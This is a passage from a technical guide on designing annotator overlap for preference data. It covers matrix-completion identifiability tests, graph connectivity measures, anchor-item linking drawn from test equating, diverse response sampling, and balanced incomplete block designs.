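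Each extra dimension requires one more judge per item. Suppose the rank is 2 and only Ana and Ben judge R1. If we know their weights, their two ratings give two equations for R1's two features, so we can place R1 on the map. But we could do this whatever the ratings were, so they give us no information about Ana and Ben. If Cleo also judges R1, we can predict her rating from the first two, so her actual rating is evidence about the weights of all three.

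*A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) builds its theory on the observation that an item's first r judgements only place the item, and one more adds one constraint on the annotators. Fixing the relative positions of m annotators takes r(m − r) constraints. For the team's 57 annotators at rank 2, the minimum for ratings without noise is therefore 110 items with three judges each, or 330 judgements, about 7% of the budget.

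The placement of the judgements also matters. *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Király, Theran and Tomioka, 2012) proves that in every workable plan, each annotator and each item has at least r judgements, and the graph is r-edge-connected, meaning that it stays connected if any r − 1 judgements are removed. The proof also gives a stricter rule for dividing the annotators and items into two groups. If each group has at least r annotators and r items, at least r² judgements must link the two groups.

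Items judged by fewer than r annotators can't be placed on the map, so the team can delete them and test the rest. Deleting items leaves some annotators with fewer judgements, so the team should repeat the check until it removes nothing more.

### Why aligning r axes takes r shared items

A plan can satisfy all these conditions and still fail. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev each judge R1 to R4, and Eli, Fay, Gus and Hana each judge R4 to R7. R4 connects the graph, so the plan links everyone's severity. A map of rank 2 has 2 × (8 + 7 − 2) = 26 unknowns, fewer than the 32 judgements. Everyone judges four items, every item has at least four judges, and four judgements cross between the groups, which is just enough.

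But researchers can't tell from this plan whether the two groups have similar tastes. Suppose R4 scores 1 on the first dimension and 0 on the second, and researchers reverse the sign of the second dimension for Eli's group and for R5 to R7. If Eli's weights were 1 and 2 and R5's features were 1 and 1, Eli's utility for R5 was 1 + 2 = 3. It is still 3 after the reversal, because −2 times −1 is 2. Eli's utility for R4 doesn't change either, because R4 scores 0 on the second dimension. But Eli's predicted utility for R1, which scores 0 and 1, changes from 2 to −2. Both solutions fit every rating perfectly, so researchers can't determine from the ratings whether Eli would like or dislike R1. The same problem arises if R4 has nonzero scores on both dimensions, because researchers can always rotate the axes so that R4 lies on the first one.

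The general argument starts by fitting each group separately, which gives two maps with different arbitrary axes. An r-by-r table of numbers, M, converts positions on one map into positions on the other:

position on second map = M × position on first map

M has r² unknown numbers. Each item that both groups judge has a position on both maps, which gives r equations, one per axis. Finding M therefore takes r shared items. With only s shared items, r(r − s) of the numbers remain undetermined, which is two in the example.

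The r shared items must also be in general position, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. If one shared item's features are exactly twice another's, the two items determine only one direction between them, which leaves at least one of the r directions undetermined. Tsakiris proves the underlying lemma that two partial views of the same r-dimensional space fit together in only one way if their overlap has r dimensions.

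If ratings also include severity, the conversion needs a shift as well as M, which adds r unknowns and raises the requirement to r + 1 shared items. At rank 1, this means one item to set the unit and one to set the origin, as in the earlier conversion of Ben's scores into Ana's. Without severity, shared annotators can align the maps instead of shared items, if there are r of them, they judge plenty of items on both sides, and their weights are in general position.

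In the example, two more judgements are enough if they go to the right people. Eli and Fay could each judge R3. Having Eli judge both R2 and R3 would not work, because Eli's ratings of R3 and R4 would already fix Eli's position on the first group's map, which makes the rating of R2 predictable.

### Testing the pattern at a random point

For rank 1, counting the graph's components shows whether a planned assignment can be linked. *The Determinantal Matroid* (Nicklasson and Tsakiris, 2025) reports that complete rules of this kind are known only for ranks 1 and 2 and for the two highest ranks below that of a full table. Tsakiris had conjectured a rule for every rank, but the following pattern refutes it.

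| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Person 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Person 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Person 4 | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Person 5 | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

At rank 2, this table has 16 unknowns and 16 ratings. In the top left block of three people and three items, the eight filled cells determine the ninth, person 3's rating of R3. The bottom right block determines the same cell. Since the two values must agree, one of the 16 ratings is predictable from the others, which leaves only 15 independent ratings for 16 unknowns.

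Fortunately, a computer can test any pattern at any rank with a method from Király and colleagues:

1. Give every annotator r random weights and every item r random features.
2. For each planned judgement, write down how fast the annotator's utility for the item changes as each of the r(m + n) numbers changes. This row has the item's features in the annotator's columns, the annotator's weights in the item's columns, and zeros elsewhere.
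3. Stack the rows into a matrix, called the Jacobian, and compute how many of them are independent.

If the number of independent rows is r(m + n − r), the plan passes. Any shortfall is the number of ways the map can still change without affecting any planned rating. For the two groups of four, the Jacobian has 32 rows and 30 columns but only 24 independent rows instead of 26, and the shortfall of two corresponds to the two free numbers in M. Random weights and features are good enough for the test because almost all values give the same number of independent rows, and the chance of drawing an exception is zero.

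The same matrix can be used to test single cells. If the row for an unplanned judgement is a linear combination of the planned rows, the plan determines that judgement up to a finite number of possibilities. When the plan as a whole fails, the team can use this test to see which annotators it could still compare on which items. For 57 annotators and 1,000 items at rank 3, the Jacobian has 4,560 rows and 3,171 columns and must have 3,162 independent rows, which an ordinary laptop can check. The method also works for a model with severity, which adds one column per annotator and raises the required number of independent rows by m − r.

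If a plan passes, the table is finitely completable, meaning that only a finite number of tables of rank r agree with the planned ratings. The equations are polynomials and, like a quadratic equation, can have two separate solutions, so the team might end up with two quite different maps that both fit perfectly. A plan is uniquely completable if there is only one solution. At rank 1 the two conditions are the same. At higher ranks, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues show that a few more judgements are enough to get from finite to unique completability. With r + 1 judges per item, (r + 1)(m − r) suitably arranged items guarantee a unique solution. For the team at rank 2, that means 165 items instead of 110.

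Király and colleagues give two ways to confirm that the solution is unique. In the first, you find r + 1 annotators and r + 1 items with only one empty cell among them, calculate that cell from the others, and repeat. If this fills the whole table, the solution is unique, because each step generally allows only one value. In the second, you take a random combination of the Jacobian's rows that adds up to zero and write each row's coefficient in the corresponding cell of the annotator-by-item table. If the resulting table has rank min(m, n) − r, every finitely completable cell has only one possible value. A plan can fail either check and still have a unique solution.

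These results hold for almost every table, but exceptional tables can be harder to complete. Cosse (2026), in *Infinite families of graphs and stable completion of arbitrary matrices, Part I*, constructs patterns meant to allow unique and stable completion whatever the entries are. But the recovery method requires solving an optimisation problem whose size is a power of m × n, which makes it impractical for a table with 57,000 cells.

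### How precisely the plan links people

For severity, the team can calculate the errors exactly by treating the overlap graph as an electrical circuit. Each planned judgement is a wire with a resistance of 1 that connects an annotator to an item. The effective resistance between two annotators is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole circuit between them. Multiplying it by the noise variance of one rating gives the variance of the estimated difference in severity between the two annotators.

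If Ana and Ben share only one item, the current passes through two wires in series, so the resistance is 2. Eight shared items provide eight parallel routes, so the resistance falls to 2/8. With a noise standard deviation of one point, these resistances give the same errors as before, 1.4 and 0.5 points. The circuit calculation also includes all the indirect routes through other people.

Three possible plans for the 57 annotators each give every person 80 judgements. In the chain, each person shares 40 items with the next, and the two people at the ends use their other 40 judgements on private items. In the ring, the two people at the ends share 40 items with each other instead. The mixed plan spreads each person's 80 items as evenly as possible over the 56 others, so any two people share one or two items.

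| Plan | Items | Error between neighbours | Largest error between any two people | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2,320 | 0.22 | 1.67 | 0.06 |
| Ring | 2,280 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Mixed | 2,280 | 0.22 | about 0.22 | about 41 |

All three plans pass the connectivity test and cost the same. However, the mixed plan compares any two people as accurately as the chain compares neighbours, while the error in comparing the people at the two ends of the chain is more than seven times larger. Closing the chain into a ring halves that error without raising the cost.

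The last column measures how well connected the whole network is. For these plans, the calculation uses a Laplacian matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each annotator. The entry for each pair of people is minus half the number of items they share, and the diagonal entries make every row add up to zero. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because making everyone equally harsher changes no comparison. Jochmans and Weidner (2016) explain in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* that there is one zero eigenvalue for each component of the graph. The last column shows the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, which is called the algebraic connectivity or spectral gap.

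A small λ₂ means the plan measures some pattern of severities very badly. In the chain, this pattern is a gradual drift from lenient people at one end to harsh people at the other, which hardly shows in any comparison between neighbours. The eigenvector for λ₂ shows the pattern by giving each annotator a number. The annotators with the highest and lowest numbers most need items in common.

Weak links can also lead researchers to underestimate their errors. Jochmans and Weidner studied a weakly connected network of elementary school teachers in North Carolina, in which pupils who had several teachers link those teachers, as shared items link annotators. In a simple model of the data, the usual approximate standard errors were about 40% too small on average, and the estimates greatly exaggerated how much teachers differ. A weakly linked preference dataset could exaggerate differences between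 annotators in the same way.

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) shows that extra judgements never increase the effective resistance or reduce λ₂ in a Laplacian like the one above, so both measures are safe guides for improving a plan. Another common measure, the Cheeger constant, is the smallest share of a group's connections that one must cut to separate it from the rest. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that it responds less simply to added edges. For example, extra judgements within one group can lower it, because the links to the outside become a smaller share of the group's total.

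The mixed plan is excellent for severity but useless for a map of rank 2, since no item has more than two judges. For maps, the team can check the Jacobian's singular values, which show how strongly the ratings respond to different changes in the map. A very small but non-zero value means that some large change to the map would barely affect the ratings. The team should use plausible weights and features for this check, because precision depends on their actual values even though identifiability almost never does. Lee, Mazumder and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns*, find that a standard completion method works best when the graph is well connected and all its points have similar numbers of judgements. However, their strongest guarantees are for symmetric tables, and an annotator-by-item table is not symmetric.

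Noise also makes a unique exact fit very unlikely. *Matrix completion with deterministic pattern* (Shapiro, Xie and Zhang, 2018) shows that the number of judgements sets a threshold for the rank. For 4,560 ratings of 1,000 items by 57 people, the threshold is 4.3. Noisy ratings will almost never fit a table of rank 4 or lower exactly, and if a table of rank 5 or higher does fit, it won't be the only one. The paper therefore recommends choosing a low rank and accepting an approximate fit.

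### Applying the test to choices

When annotators choose between responses, each column of the table stands for a pair of responses to one prompt, and the entries are differences in utility, so severity cancels out. Four responses to a prompt make six pairs but only three independent columns, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. In the count of unknowns, n is the number of independent columns, so each prompt with four responses adds three to n.

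Treating the six pairs as unrelated items would hide real links. If Ana judges A against B and B against C, while Ben judges A against C, they share no item but in effect share a column. The Jacobian row for a choice between A and B should therefore contain the difference between their features in the annotator's columns, the annotator's weights in A's columns, and the negatives of those weights in B's columns. A single prompt with four responses can supply all the shared columns for a map of rank 3 if the responses differ in three independent ways and both groups judge enough of the pairs.

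If the team knew everyone's exact choice probabilities, it could convert them into utility differences and the noiseless theory would apply unchanged. A single choice gives far less information, only p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the first response. This is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.10 when p is 88%, and less than 0.01 when p is 99.3%, so pairs with an obvious winner count towards the overlap but do little to link people. If the team has measured the features, and they are uncorrelated across pairs with a standard deviation of 1, it could estimate each of Ana's weights from her 80 choices with a standard error of about 0.22 if the choices were close to even, or about 0.35 if she picked her favourite 88% of the time.

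This affects which pairs one person should compare. In a comparison graph, each response is a dot and each pair the person judges is a line between two dots. Under D-optimality, a common criterion, the best comparisons are those that minimise the joint uncertainty about all the utilities. *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) shows that this amounts to maximising a weighted count of the graph's spanning trees, which are the trees that connect all the responses. A tree's weight is the product of the information on its lines.

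If annotators make six choices among four equally good responses, judging every pair once gives 16 spanning trees. Judging only A–B, B–C and C–D, twice each, gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so it is better to judge every pair. This changes when the responses are far apart in quality, because comparing the best with the worst then adds almost no information. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) prove in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* that if an optimal plan uses the fewest possible pairs, those pairs form a path. By their formula, comparing only neighbours is best for four equally spaced responses once each response beats the next at least 74% of the time.

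A team can't use such a path without knowing the ranking in advance, and people who disagree will have different rankings. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all pairs is a reasonable default. In both real datasets that Röttger and colleagues examined, an even spread would have been more efficient than the comparisons the studies used.

Connectivity matters for choices as it does for ratings. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the estimated difference between two responses. One part of the bound depends on the effective resistance between those responses. The other depends on λ₂ for the whole graph, so a bottleneck anywhere weakens the bound for every pair. Long chains again do badly because their λ₂ is small. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) finds that when only responses close to each other in some order are compared, λ₂ is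 proportional to W²/d³ for d responses and a comparison width of W. Doubling the length of such a chain, with W fixed, divides λ₂ by eight. Both results assume that everyone shares one set of utilities, so they are only a guide when annotators disagree.

Choices also have the problem that no plan can guarantee finite utility estimates. Han and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 theorem that the best-fitting utilities are finite only if a trail of wins leads from every response to every other. If response A wins every comparison, for instance, raising its utility always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. Suppose Ana is indifferent between four responses and judges all six pairs once. Only 24 of the 64 equally likely outcomes give finite estimates, and finite estimates would be even less likely if she had clear preferences. If she judged only three pairs that form a path, the estimates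 would never be finite. The team can estimate this risk by simulating answers to its planned items, but it will almost certainly have to combine information across annotators instead of fitting each person's utilities separately.

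## Giving every annotator a common set of anchor items

The simplest way to connect the overlap graph is to have everyone judge the same few items, called anchors, and fill the rest of each person's list with different items. Examination boards have used this design for decades. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces it to the SAT, the American college entrance test, which came out in two editions in 1938 and used anchor questions to align scores in 1941.

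### How examination boards compare unequal groups

Suppose one group of students takes form X of a test and another takes form Y, each worth 100 marks. The first group averages 60 and the second averages 66. As with Ana and Ben, the difference has two possible explanations. Form Y may be easier, or the second group may be stronger.

Now suppose 20 of the marks on each form come from the same questions. If both groups average 12 on this part, they seem equally strong, and form Y is probably about six marks easier. If the second group averages 13.2 instead, it is ahead by 6% of the marks on the shared part, just as it is on the whole test, so the forms seem equally hard and the second group is stronger.

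Testing specialists call this the design for nonequivalent groups with an anchor test, or NEAT. Its terms translate easily:

| In testing | In annotation |
|---|---|
| Test taker | Annotator |
| Question | Item |
| Form | Batch (the items that one annotator or group receives) |
| Ability | Leniency, the opposite of severity |
| Easiness of a form | Quality of the responses in a batch |

The comparison assumes invariance, meaning that the anchors hold the same relative positions for everyone. Moses uses "equating" only for conversions that meet strict conditions, including being the same in every subgroup. Conversions between people with different tastes will rarely meet that condition, so a team can usually link its annotators but not equate them.

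Anchors can link whole batches of annotators or single people. If the team hires 57 annotators this year and 40 more next year, it can link the two batches by giving the newcomers the same anchors, without rehiring anyone. It can also compare two individuals, such as Ana and Ben, by treating each as a group of one. This takes more anchors than comparing large groups, because one person's lapses average out only over anchors, while a group's also average out over its members.

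### Mean and linear linking

Suppose Ana and Ben both rate four anchors.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Mean linking assumes that the two scales differ only by a constant:

Ben's score on Ana's scale = Ben's score + (Ana's anchor average − Ben's anchor average)

Ben's average is two points lower, so his 4 becomes a 6 and his 2 becomes a 4. Linear linking also allows one person to use more of the scale than the other:

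Ben's score on Ana's scale = Ana's anchor average + (Ana's anchor SD / Ben's anchor SD) × (Ben's score − Ben's anchor average)

where SD is the standard deviation. Ana's ratings are twice as spread out as Ben's, so Ben's 4 becomes 5 + 2 × (4 − 3) = 7, and his 2 becomes a 3. A 5 from Ben would become a 9, which is off the seven-point scale. Linear linking often has this trouble near the ends.

A regression looks similar, but it multiplies the ratio of the spreads by the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 0.5 here. For an item that Ben rates 4, it predicts that Ana would give 5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 6. For an item that Ana rates 6, it predicts that Ben would give 3.25, not 4. Regression is suitable for predicting a person's rating, because a good prediction stays close to the average. But on a common scale, converting a score and then converting it back should return the original,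 and regression doesn't do this.

When two groups share only the anchors, the team can use what testers call chained linking, which applies the linear formula twice. The team uses the first group's ratings to convert scores on the first batch to the anchor scale, then uses the second group's ratings to convert from the anchor scale to the scale of the second batch.

For single annotators, mean linking is usually safer because the ratio of two spreads is hard to estimate from a short list of anchors. With ten anchors and a correlation of 0.7 between two people's ratings, the estimated ratio will typically be wrong by about a quarter, which causes larger errors in the adjusted scores of responses further from the average. Stretching Ben's scores also does not show that he feels as strongly as Ana does, for the reasons given earlier about units of utility.

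### The number of anchors

The precision of a mean link depends on the residual spread, which is how far ratings typically fall from what quality and severity predict. Suppose this spread is 0.8 points. With 16 anchors, the standard error of one annotator's severity is 0.8/√16 = 0.20 points. The difference between two annotators' severities includes both of their errors, so its standard error is √2 × 0.20 = 0.28 points.

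| Anchors | Error in one annotator's severity | Error in the difference between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Halving the error takes four times as many anchors. These figures assume the quality of the anchors is known, which is nearly true when 57 people rate each one.

The residual contains lasting taste as well as passing noise, and repeating an anchor reduces only the noise. Suppose taste has a spread of 0.6 and noise a spread of 0.53, which combine to a spread of 0.8. If Ana judges the 16 anchors twice, the error in her severity falls from 0.20 to 0.18. If she instead judges 32 different anchors once each, which takes the same number of judgements, it falls to 0.14.

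A common rule of thumb, from a textbook by Kolen and Brennan, is that anchors should make up about 20% of a long test, or 16 out of 80 judgements. Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, checked the rule on simulated tests of 25 questions with 3, 5, 7 or 9 anchors. When the questions fitted the statistical model, even three anchors were enough to estimate the groups' averages without noticeable bias. When some questions separated strong students from weak ones more sharply than the model assumes, the estimated averages were slightly too low unless there were nine anchors, though the bias was always below 10%. The paper recommends "7 (36%)" anchors for such cases, but seven out of 25 is 28%. Nine out of 25 is 36%, and the paper's results also support using nine.

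Studies of examiners are closer to annotation, since examiners also judge other people's work. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns on the stability*, used a practical exam that 113 medical students took in front of eight separate groups of examiners. No two groups saw the same students, so the examiners also scored four filmed performances. Based on the video scores, the gap between the harshest and most lenient groups was 1.3 times the standard deviation of student ability, so correcting for it mattered a great deal to some students.

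Yeates and colleagues then deleted some of the video scores and recalculated each student's adjustment, the number of marks the correction added or took away. The median correlation between the new and original adjustments was 0.93 with three videos, 0.85 with two, and 0.52 with one.

Those correlations are inflated because the smaller sets of videos were all part of the set of four. A fairer test compares two pairs that have no video in common, which gave correlations of only 0.41, 0.58 and 0.62. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a correlation of 0.58 between sets of two implies about 0.73 between different sets of four and 0.85 between different sets of eight. The choice of video also made a large difference. Adjustments based on one video had a correlation of 0.91 with those based on all four, while for another video the correlation was only 0.36.

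A simulation by Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, looks much more reassuring. According to Yeates and colleagues, its results with three, six and eight linking performances correlated at 0.99 or better. Yeates and colleagues treat this as a conflict with their own findings, but the difference may come partly from what each study correlated. Final scores mostly reflect how good the students are, so they will agree closely even if the corrections for severity don't, which makes correlating the corrections alone a stricter test. Wind and Jones also found that a small linking set harmed estimates for raters more than estimates for examinees or tasks, and the rater estimates are the ones that matter to a team comparing annotators.

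Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, used simulations to find the fewest common raters and tasks needed to link two tests taken by different examinees. A link was accurate enough if its error was no larger than is normal between tests that need no linking. With 100 examinees and no missing ratings, one common rater and two common tasks were enough, even when the second group was half a standard deviation weaker. With 80% of the ratings missing, it took about six common raters and tasks in total. With 1,000 examinees and 20 raters, it took ten, or twelve when 90% of the ratings were missing. One or two more were needed if some of the common raters and tasks changed slightly between the tests. Uto contrasts these numbers with Linacre's older rule of at least five common raters and five common tasks, for which Linacre gave no justification.

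Every examinee performs each common task, so one task supplies as many performances as there are examinees. Uto's six common tasks are therefore not equivalent to six anchor items. Uto's standard also becomes easier to meet as more ratings are missing. With 80% missing, a link could pass with about twice the error allowed for complete data.

Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023) address the same difficulty in large testing programmes, where the usual ways of assigning raters leave most of the table empty and make the effects of individual raters hard to estimate. In *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, they examine the different types of connection that a linkage set, a shared collection of responses, can create.

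### Large groups and short anchors

Hiring more people doesn't always make up for a short anchor. The best evidence comes from *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025), which compared 69 linking methods on 1,000 real examinations with at least 5,000 candidates each. Benton and Carroll split each exam's questions into two forms with some questions in common, and used all the candidates to work out which scores on the two forms truly corresponded. They then gave each form to a different sample of candidates and measured how far each method's conversion was from the true one, as a percentage of the maximum mark.

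They varied the number of candidates per form (50 to 2,000), the overlap between the forms (18% to 40% of each form's marks), and the difference between the groups. To make very unequal groups, they picked a question that about half the candidates got right and split the candidates by whether they had answered it correctly. These groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. In the other conditions, they formed the groups at random or mixed the two procedures. There were 60 scenarios in total.

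One classical method, frequency estimation, matches people by their anchor scores. To estimate how the first group would have done on the second group's form, it assumes that people with the same anchor score would do equally well. These are its median errors without smoothing:

| Groups | Candidates per form | 18% overlap | 40% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 50 | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| Very unequal | 2,000 | 6.5% | 3.3% |
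| Random | 2,000 | 0.5% | within 0.1 points of the error at 18% |

With very unequal groups and a short anchor, increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 2,000 hardly reduced the error. Some of the error is a bias that adding candidates cannot remove. A member of the weaker group who does well on a few anchor questions has probably been lucky, so matching that person with someone from the stronger group who has the same anchor score overstates the weaker group member's ability. The same bias would arise if a team matched annotators by their average rating on five anchor items. A harsh annotator who happened to be generous on all five would be matched with someone who is always generous, and the correction for severity would be too small.

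Methods based on the Rasch model were far less sensitive. This model resembles Bradley–Terry, because the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In the version Benton and Carroll tested for this comparison, the scenarios often changed the error by one percentage point or less. That version estimates ability from all of a person's answers, instead of matching people on their anchor score. Benton and Carroll suggest such a model as a good default, although more flexible models did better with 500 or more candidates per form and unequal groups. They ran each anchor length separately, with different random questions, so comparisons between lengths are a little less exact than those between groups.

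When groups were formed at random, the number of anchor items hardly mattered because the groups were already equally able. A team that randomly assigns annotators to batches can therefore compare the batches with few anchors or none. If it recruits one batch in the United States and the next in India, it will need more anchors. Random assignment also doesn't help compare individual annotators, such as Ana and Ben, because it doesn't make them any more alike.

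### Choosing the anchors

The anchors should resemble the other items, since the team will apply what it learns from the anchors to the rest. In the example of R7 and R8, Ben's apparent severity depended on the mix of formal and chatty responses. Suppose his tastes lower his ratings of formal responses by one point and raise his ratings of chatty ones by one point. If half of all items are formal but seven of the ten anchors are, he will look (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 points harsher than he is. This bias is larger than the standard error of 0.25, and recruiting more annotators would not reduce it. Using five anchors of each kind would remove it. The anchors should also match the other items in topic, language and conversation length.

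The anchors also need to suit the rating scale. If they are all excellent, Ana and Cleo may both give every one a 7, even though Cleo is more lenient and would have gone higher if she could. Moses reports that the usual advice is to match the average difficulty of the anchors to that of the whole test, but not necessarily the spread. Matching the average is enough for mean linking, but linear linking needs both good and bad responses among the anchors because it estimates how much of the scale each person uses. Fischer and colleagues add that when two groups differ a lot, the anchors should cover the range of both.

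Real raters don't always behave as this reasoning suggests. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford and Wolfe (2000) had every rater in a session of the Test of Spoken English score six benchmark tapes on top of their normal work. The raters otherwise had very few speakers in common. Every set of benchmarks the study tried, including single tapes, connected all the raters, but the links were most stable with tapes of the best speakers and least stable with those of the weakest. Tapes that were harder to rate, because the speaker did better on some questions than on others, gave more stable links than tapes of consistent speakers, possibly because nearly all raters give an easy tape the same score, which hides their differences in severity. Neither the study nor later work has settled the matter, so a team should try out its candidate anchors on a few people before giving them to everyone.

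Anchors can fail if annotators treat them differently from other items. Moses recommends putting shared questions in similar positions on both forms, and disguising any separate anchor section so that people try equally hard on it. A block of ten anchors at the start of an annotation task would measure how severe people are before they have settled in. A block at the end would measure how severe they are when tired, and would miss everyone who stopped early. With 80 judgements and ten anchors, the team can instead put an anchor in every eighth position, in the same format as the other items, and vary the order of the anchors so that no anchor always comes last.

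A few spare anchors are also useful, because some anchors will turn out to be faulty when the team checks the link and others may go out of date. For example, next year's annotators may judge a response about a serving politician quite differently from this year's.

### Anchors that separate people's tastes

The anchor items that best measure annotators' severity are poor at showing how their tastes differ. Suppose there are ten anchors, each a choice between a correct answer and a plainly wrong one. Ana, who likes formal responses, and Ben, who dislikes them, will both pick the correct answer every time. The ten pairs connect them in the overlap graph, but their choices are identical. A pair of equally correct answers, one formal and one chatty, would show the difference in their preferences.

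If the map covers length and formality, the anchors must also vary the two independently. Some pairs should contain a short formal response and a long chatty one, and others should differ only in length or only in formality.

Even well-chosen anchors give only rough estimates of an individual's preferences. The earlier calculation gave a weight a standard error of 0.22 after 80 nearly even choices, and with ten choices the standard error rises to 0.63. If Ana's weight on formality is 1 and Ben's is −1, the estimated difference would be 2 with a standard error of about 0.9, which is barely enough to tell them apart even though their tastes are opposite.

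Examination boards remove anchor items that work differently for different groups. An annotation team that did the same would lose its most informative items about taste. If the team collects ratings, it should choose some anchors that represent the whole pool, to measure how severely each annotator rates, and others that bring out disagreement. If it collects only choices between items, an annotator's severity applies to both items and cancels out, so the team can concentrate on pairs that divide people.

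Such pairs are hard to find because chatbots' answers to the same prompt tend to express the same values. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues looked at two dimensions on which people's values differ around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on physical and economic security ("survival") to an emphasis on self-expression. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never produces the religious reply, adding more annotators won't show who would have preferred it.

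Developers usually generate the options by sampling several responses independently from a model. Zhang and colleagues did this with 21 models on everyday prompts and counted how often a set of four responses included at least one that expressed a given value. They then asked each model to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

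| | Sets with a traditional response | Sets with a survival response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 15% | 30% |
| Negatively correlated sampling | 60% | 53% |

The instruction did not name any of these values. Making word choice more random was no substitute, since it did not reliably widen the range of values.

The difference is large for a small set of anchors. With ordinary sampling of four responses for each of ten prompts, probably only one or two prompts would include a traditional response, and there is about a 20% chance that none would. With negatively correlated sampling, the expected number of prompts that include one is six.

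Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a preference for each of the four values from the two kinds of options. GPT-4o made the choices in place of human annotators, so the test evaluates only the options. After fine-tuning on choices among ordinary samples, models expressed the desired value more than the original model did only about half the time, no better than chance. With varied options this rose to about 70–90%, and varied options from one model worked much better than ordinary samples from 21 models.

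Since 40% of the varied sets still had no traditional response, a team should check its anchors by hand or write them. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs for a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. For each of 60 prompts, they edited three responses, one for each end of a value dimension and one in between, and had them professionally translated into the local languages. This is feasible for a few dozen anchors but not for thousands of items. However, hand-made contrasts may be sharper than any in the rest of the dataset. A strong preference for religious replies matters little when the prompt asks for a spreadsheet formula, so the team should not use these anchors to estimate how much people disagree in general.

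### Ten anchors in the running example

Suppose the team gives all 57 annotators the same 10 anchors, plus 70 items each that nobody else sees. The dataset then covers 57 × 70 + 10 = 4,000 items. It would cover 4,560 if no item were repeated, so linking everyone reduces coverage by 560 items, or about 12%.

Every pair of annotators shares exactly ten items. With a residual spread of 0.8, the standard error of the difference in severity is 0.36 for every pair, and no two annotators have to be compared through a long chain of others. Losing one anchor would raise the standard error only to 0.38. But every comparison depends on the same ten items, so an unrepresentative set would distort them all.

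The anchor plan also links people less precisely than the mixed plan, in which two people judge each item. With the one-point noise used to compare the earlier plans, the anchor plan has an error of 0.45 between any two people. The mixed plan had an error of about 0.22, but it covered only 2,280 items.

The anchor plan's weakness is that 3,990 of its 4,000 items have only one judge each. If Ana gives one of her own items a 6, the team can correct for her severity, but it can't tell whether the response is good or merely suits her. It can tell whether others disagree with her only on the ten anchors. An item with a single judge adds nothing to a map of rank 2 with unknown features, so 87.5% of the budget would not help the team compare tastes. The remaining 570 judgements outnumber the 130 unknowns in a map of 57 people and ten items, but that map would not extend to any other item unless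 the researchers measured the items' features themselves.

Going from 10 anchors to 16 would reduce the error between two annotators from 0.36 to 0.28. But each anchor takes a judgement from all 57 annotators, so adding six would mean annotating 336 fewer items overall.

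## Spreading overlap evenly with balanced incomplete blocks

A balanced incomplete block design spreads the overlap across the whole dataset instead of concentrating it in a few anchors. No annotator judges every item, but every item has the same number of judges, and every pair of items appears together on the same number of annotators' lists.

Frank Yates introduced these designs in the 1930s for farm experiments, where a field (the "block") might not have room for every variety under test. Here the annotators are the blocks and the items are the varieties. In *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, Bailey and Cameron (2011) use the term "queen-bee designs" for plans like the anchor plan, in which some item is on every list.

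### The five numbers

Five numbers describe a balanced design. Two of them are written r and λ, and in this section these symbols do not refer to the rank of a map or the eigenvalue λ₂.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | number of items |
| b | number of annotators |
| r | annotators per item |
| k | items per annotator |
| λ | annotators who judge both of any two items |

The numbers depend on each other. The b annotators make k judgements each, and the v items receive r judgements each. Both products count the same judgements, so

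bk = vr

Now take one item and count its meetings with other items. It has r annotators, each of whom judges k − 1 other items, which makes r(k − 1) meetings. But there are v − 1 other items, and it meets each of them λ times. Therefore

λ(v − 1) = r(k − 1)

A third condition, Fisher's inequality, requires b to be at least v, so a balanced design needs at least as many annotators as items.

These conditions rule out most of the plans a team might want. In *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions*, Niu and Rosenberger (2018) describe this problem at their university, which wanted a fairer way to judge student posters. With 201 posters, five per judge and λ = 1, the second equation gives r = 200/4 = 50 judges per poster. The first then gives b = 201 × 50/5 = 2,010 judges, but the university usually had about 100.

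### Seven annotators and seven items

The standard small example has seven annotators, seven items and three items each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
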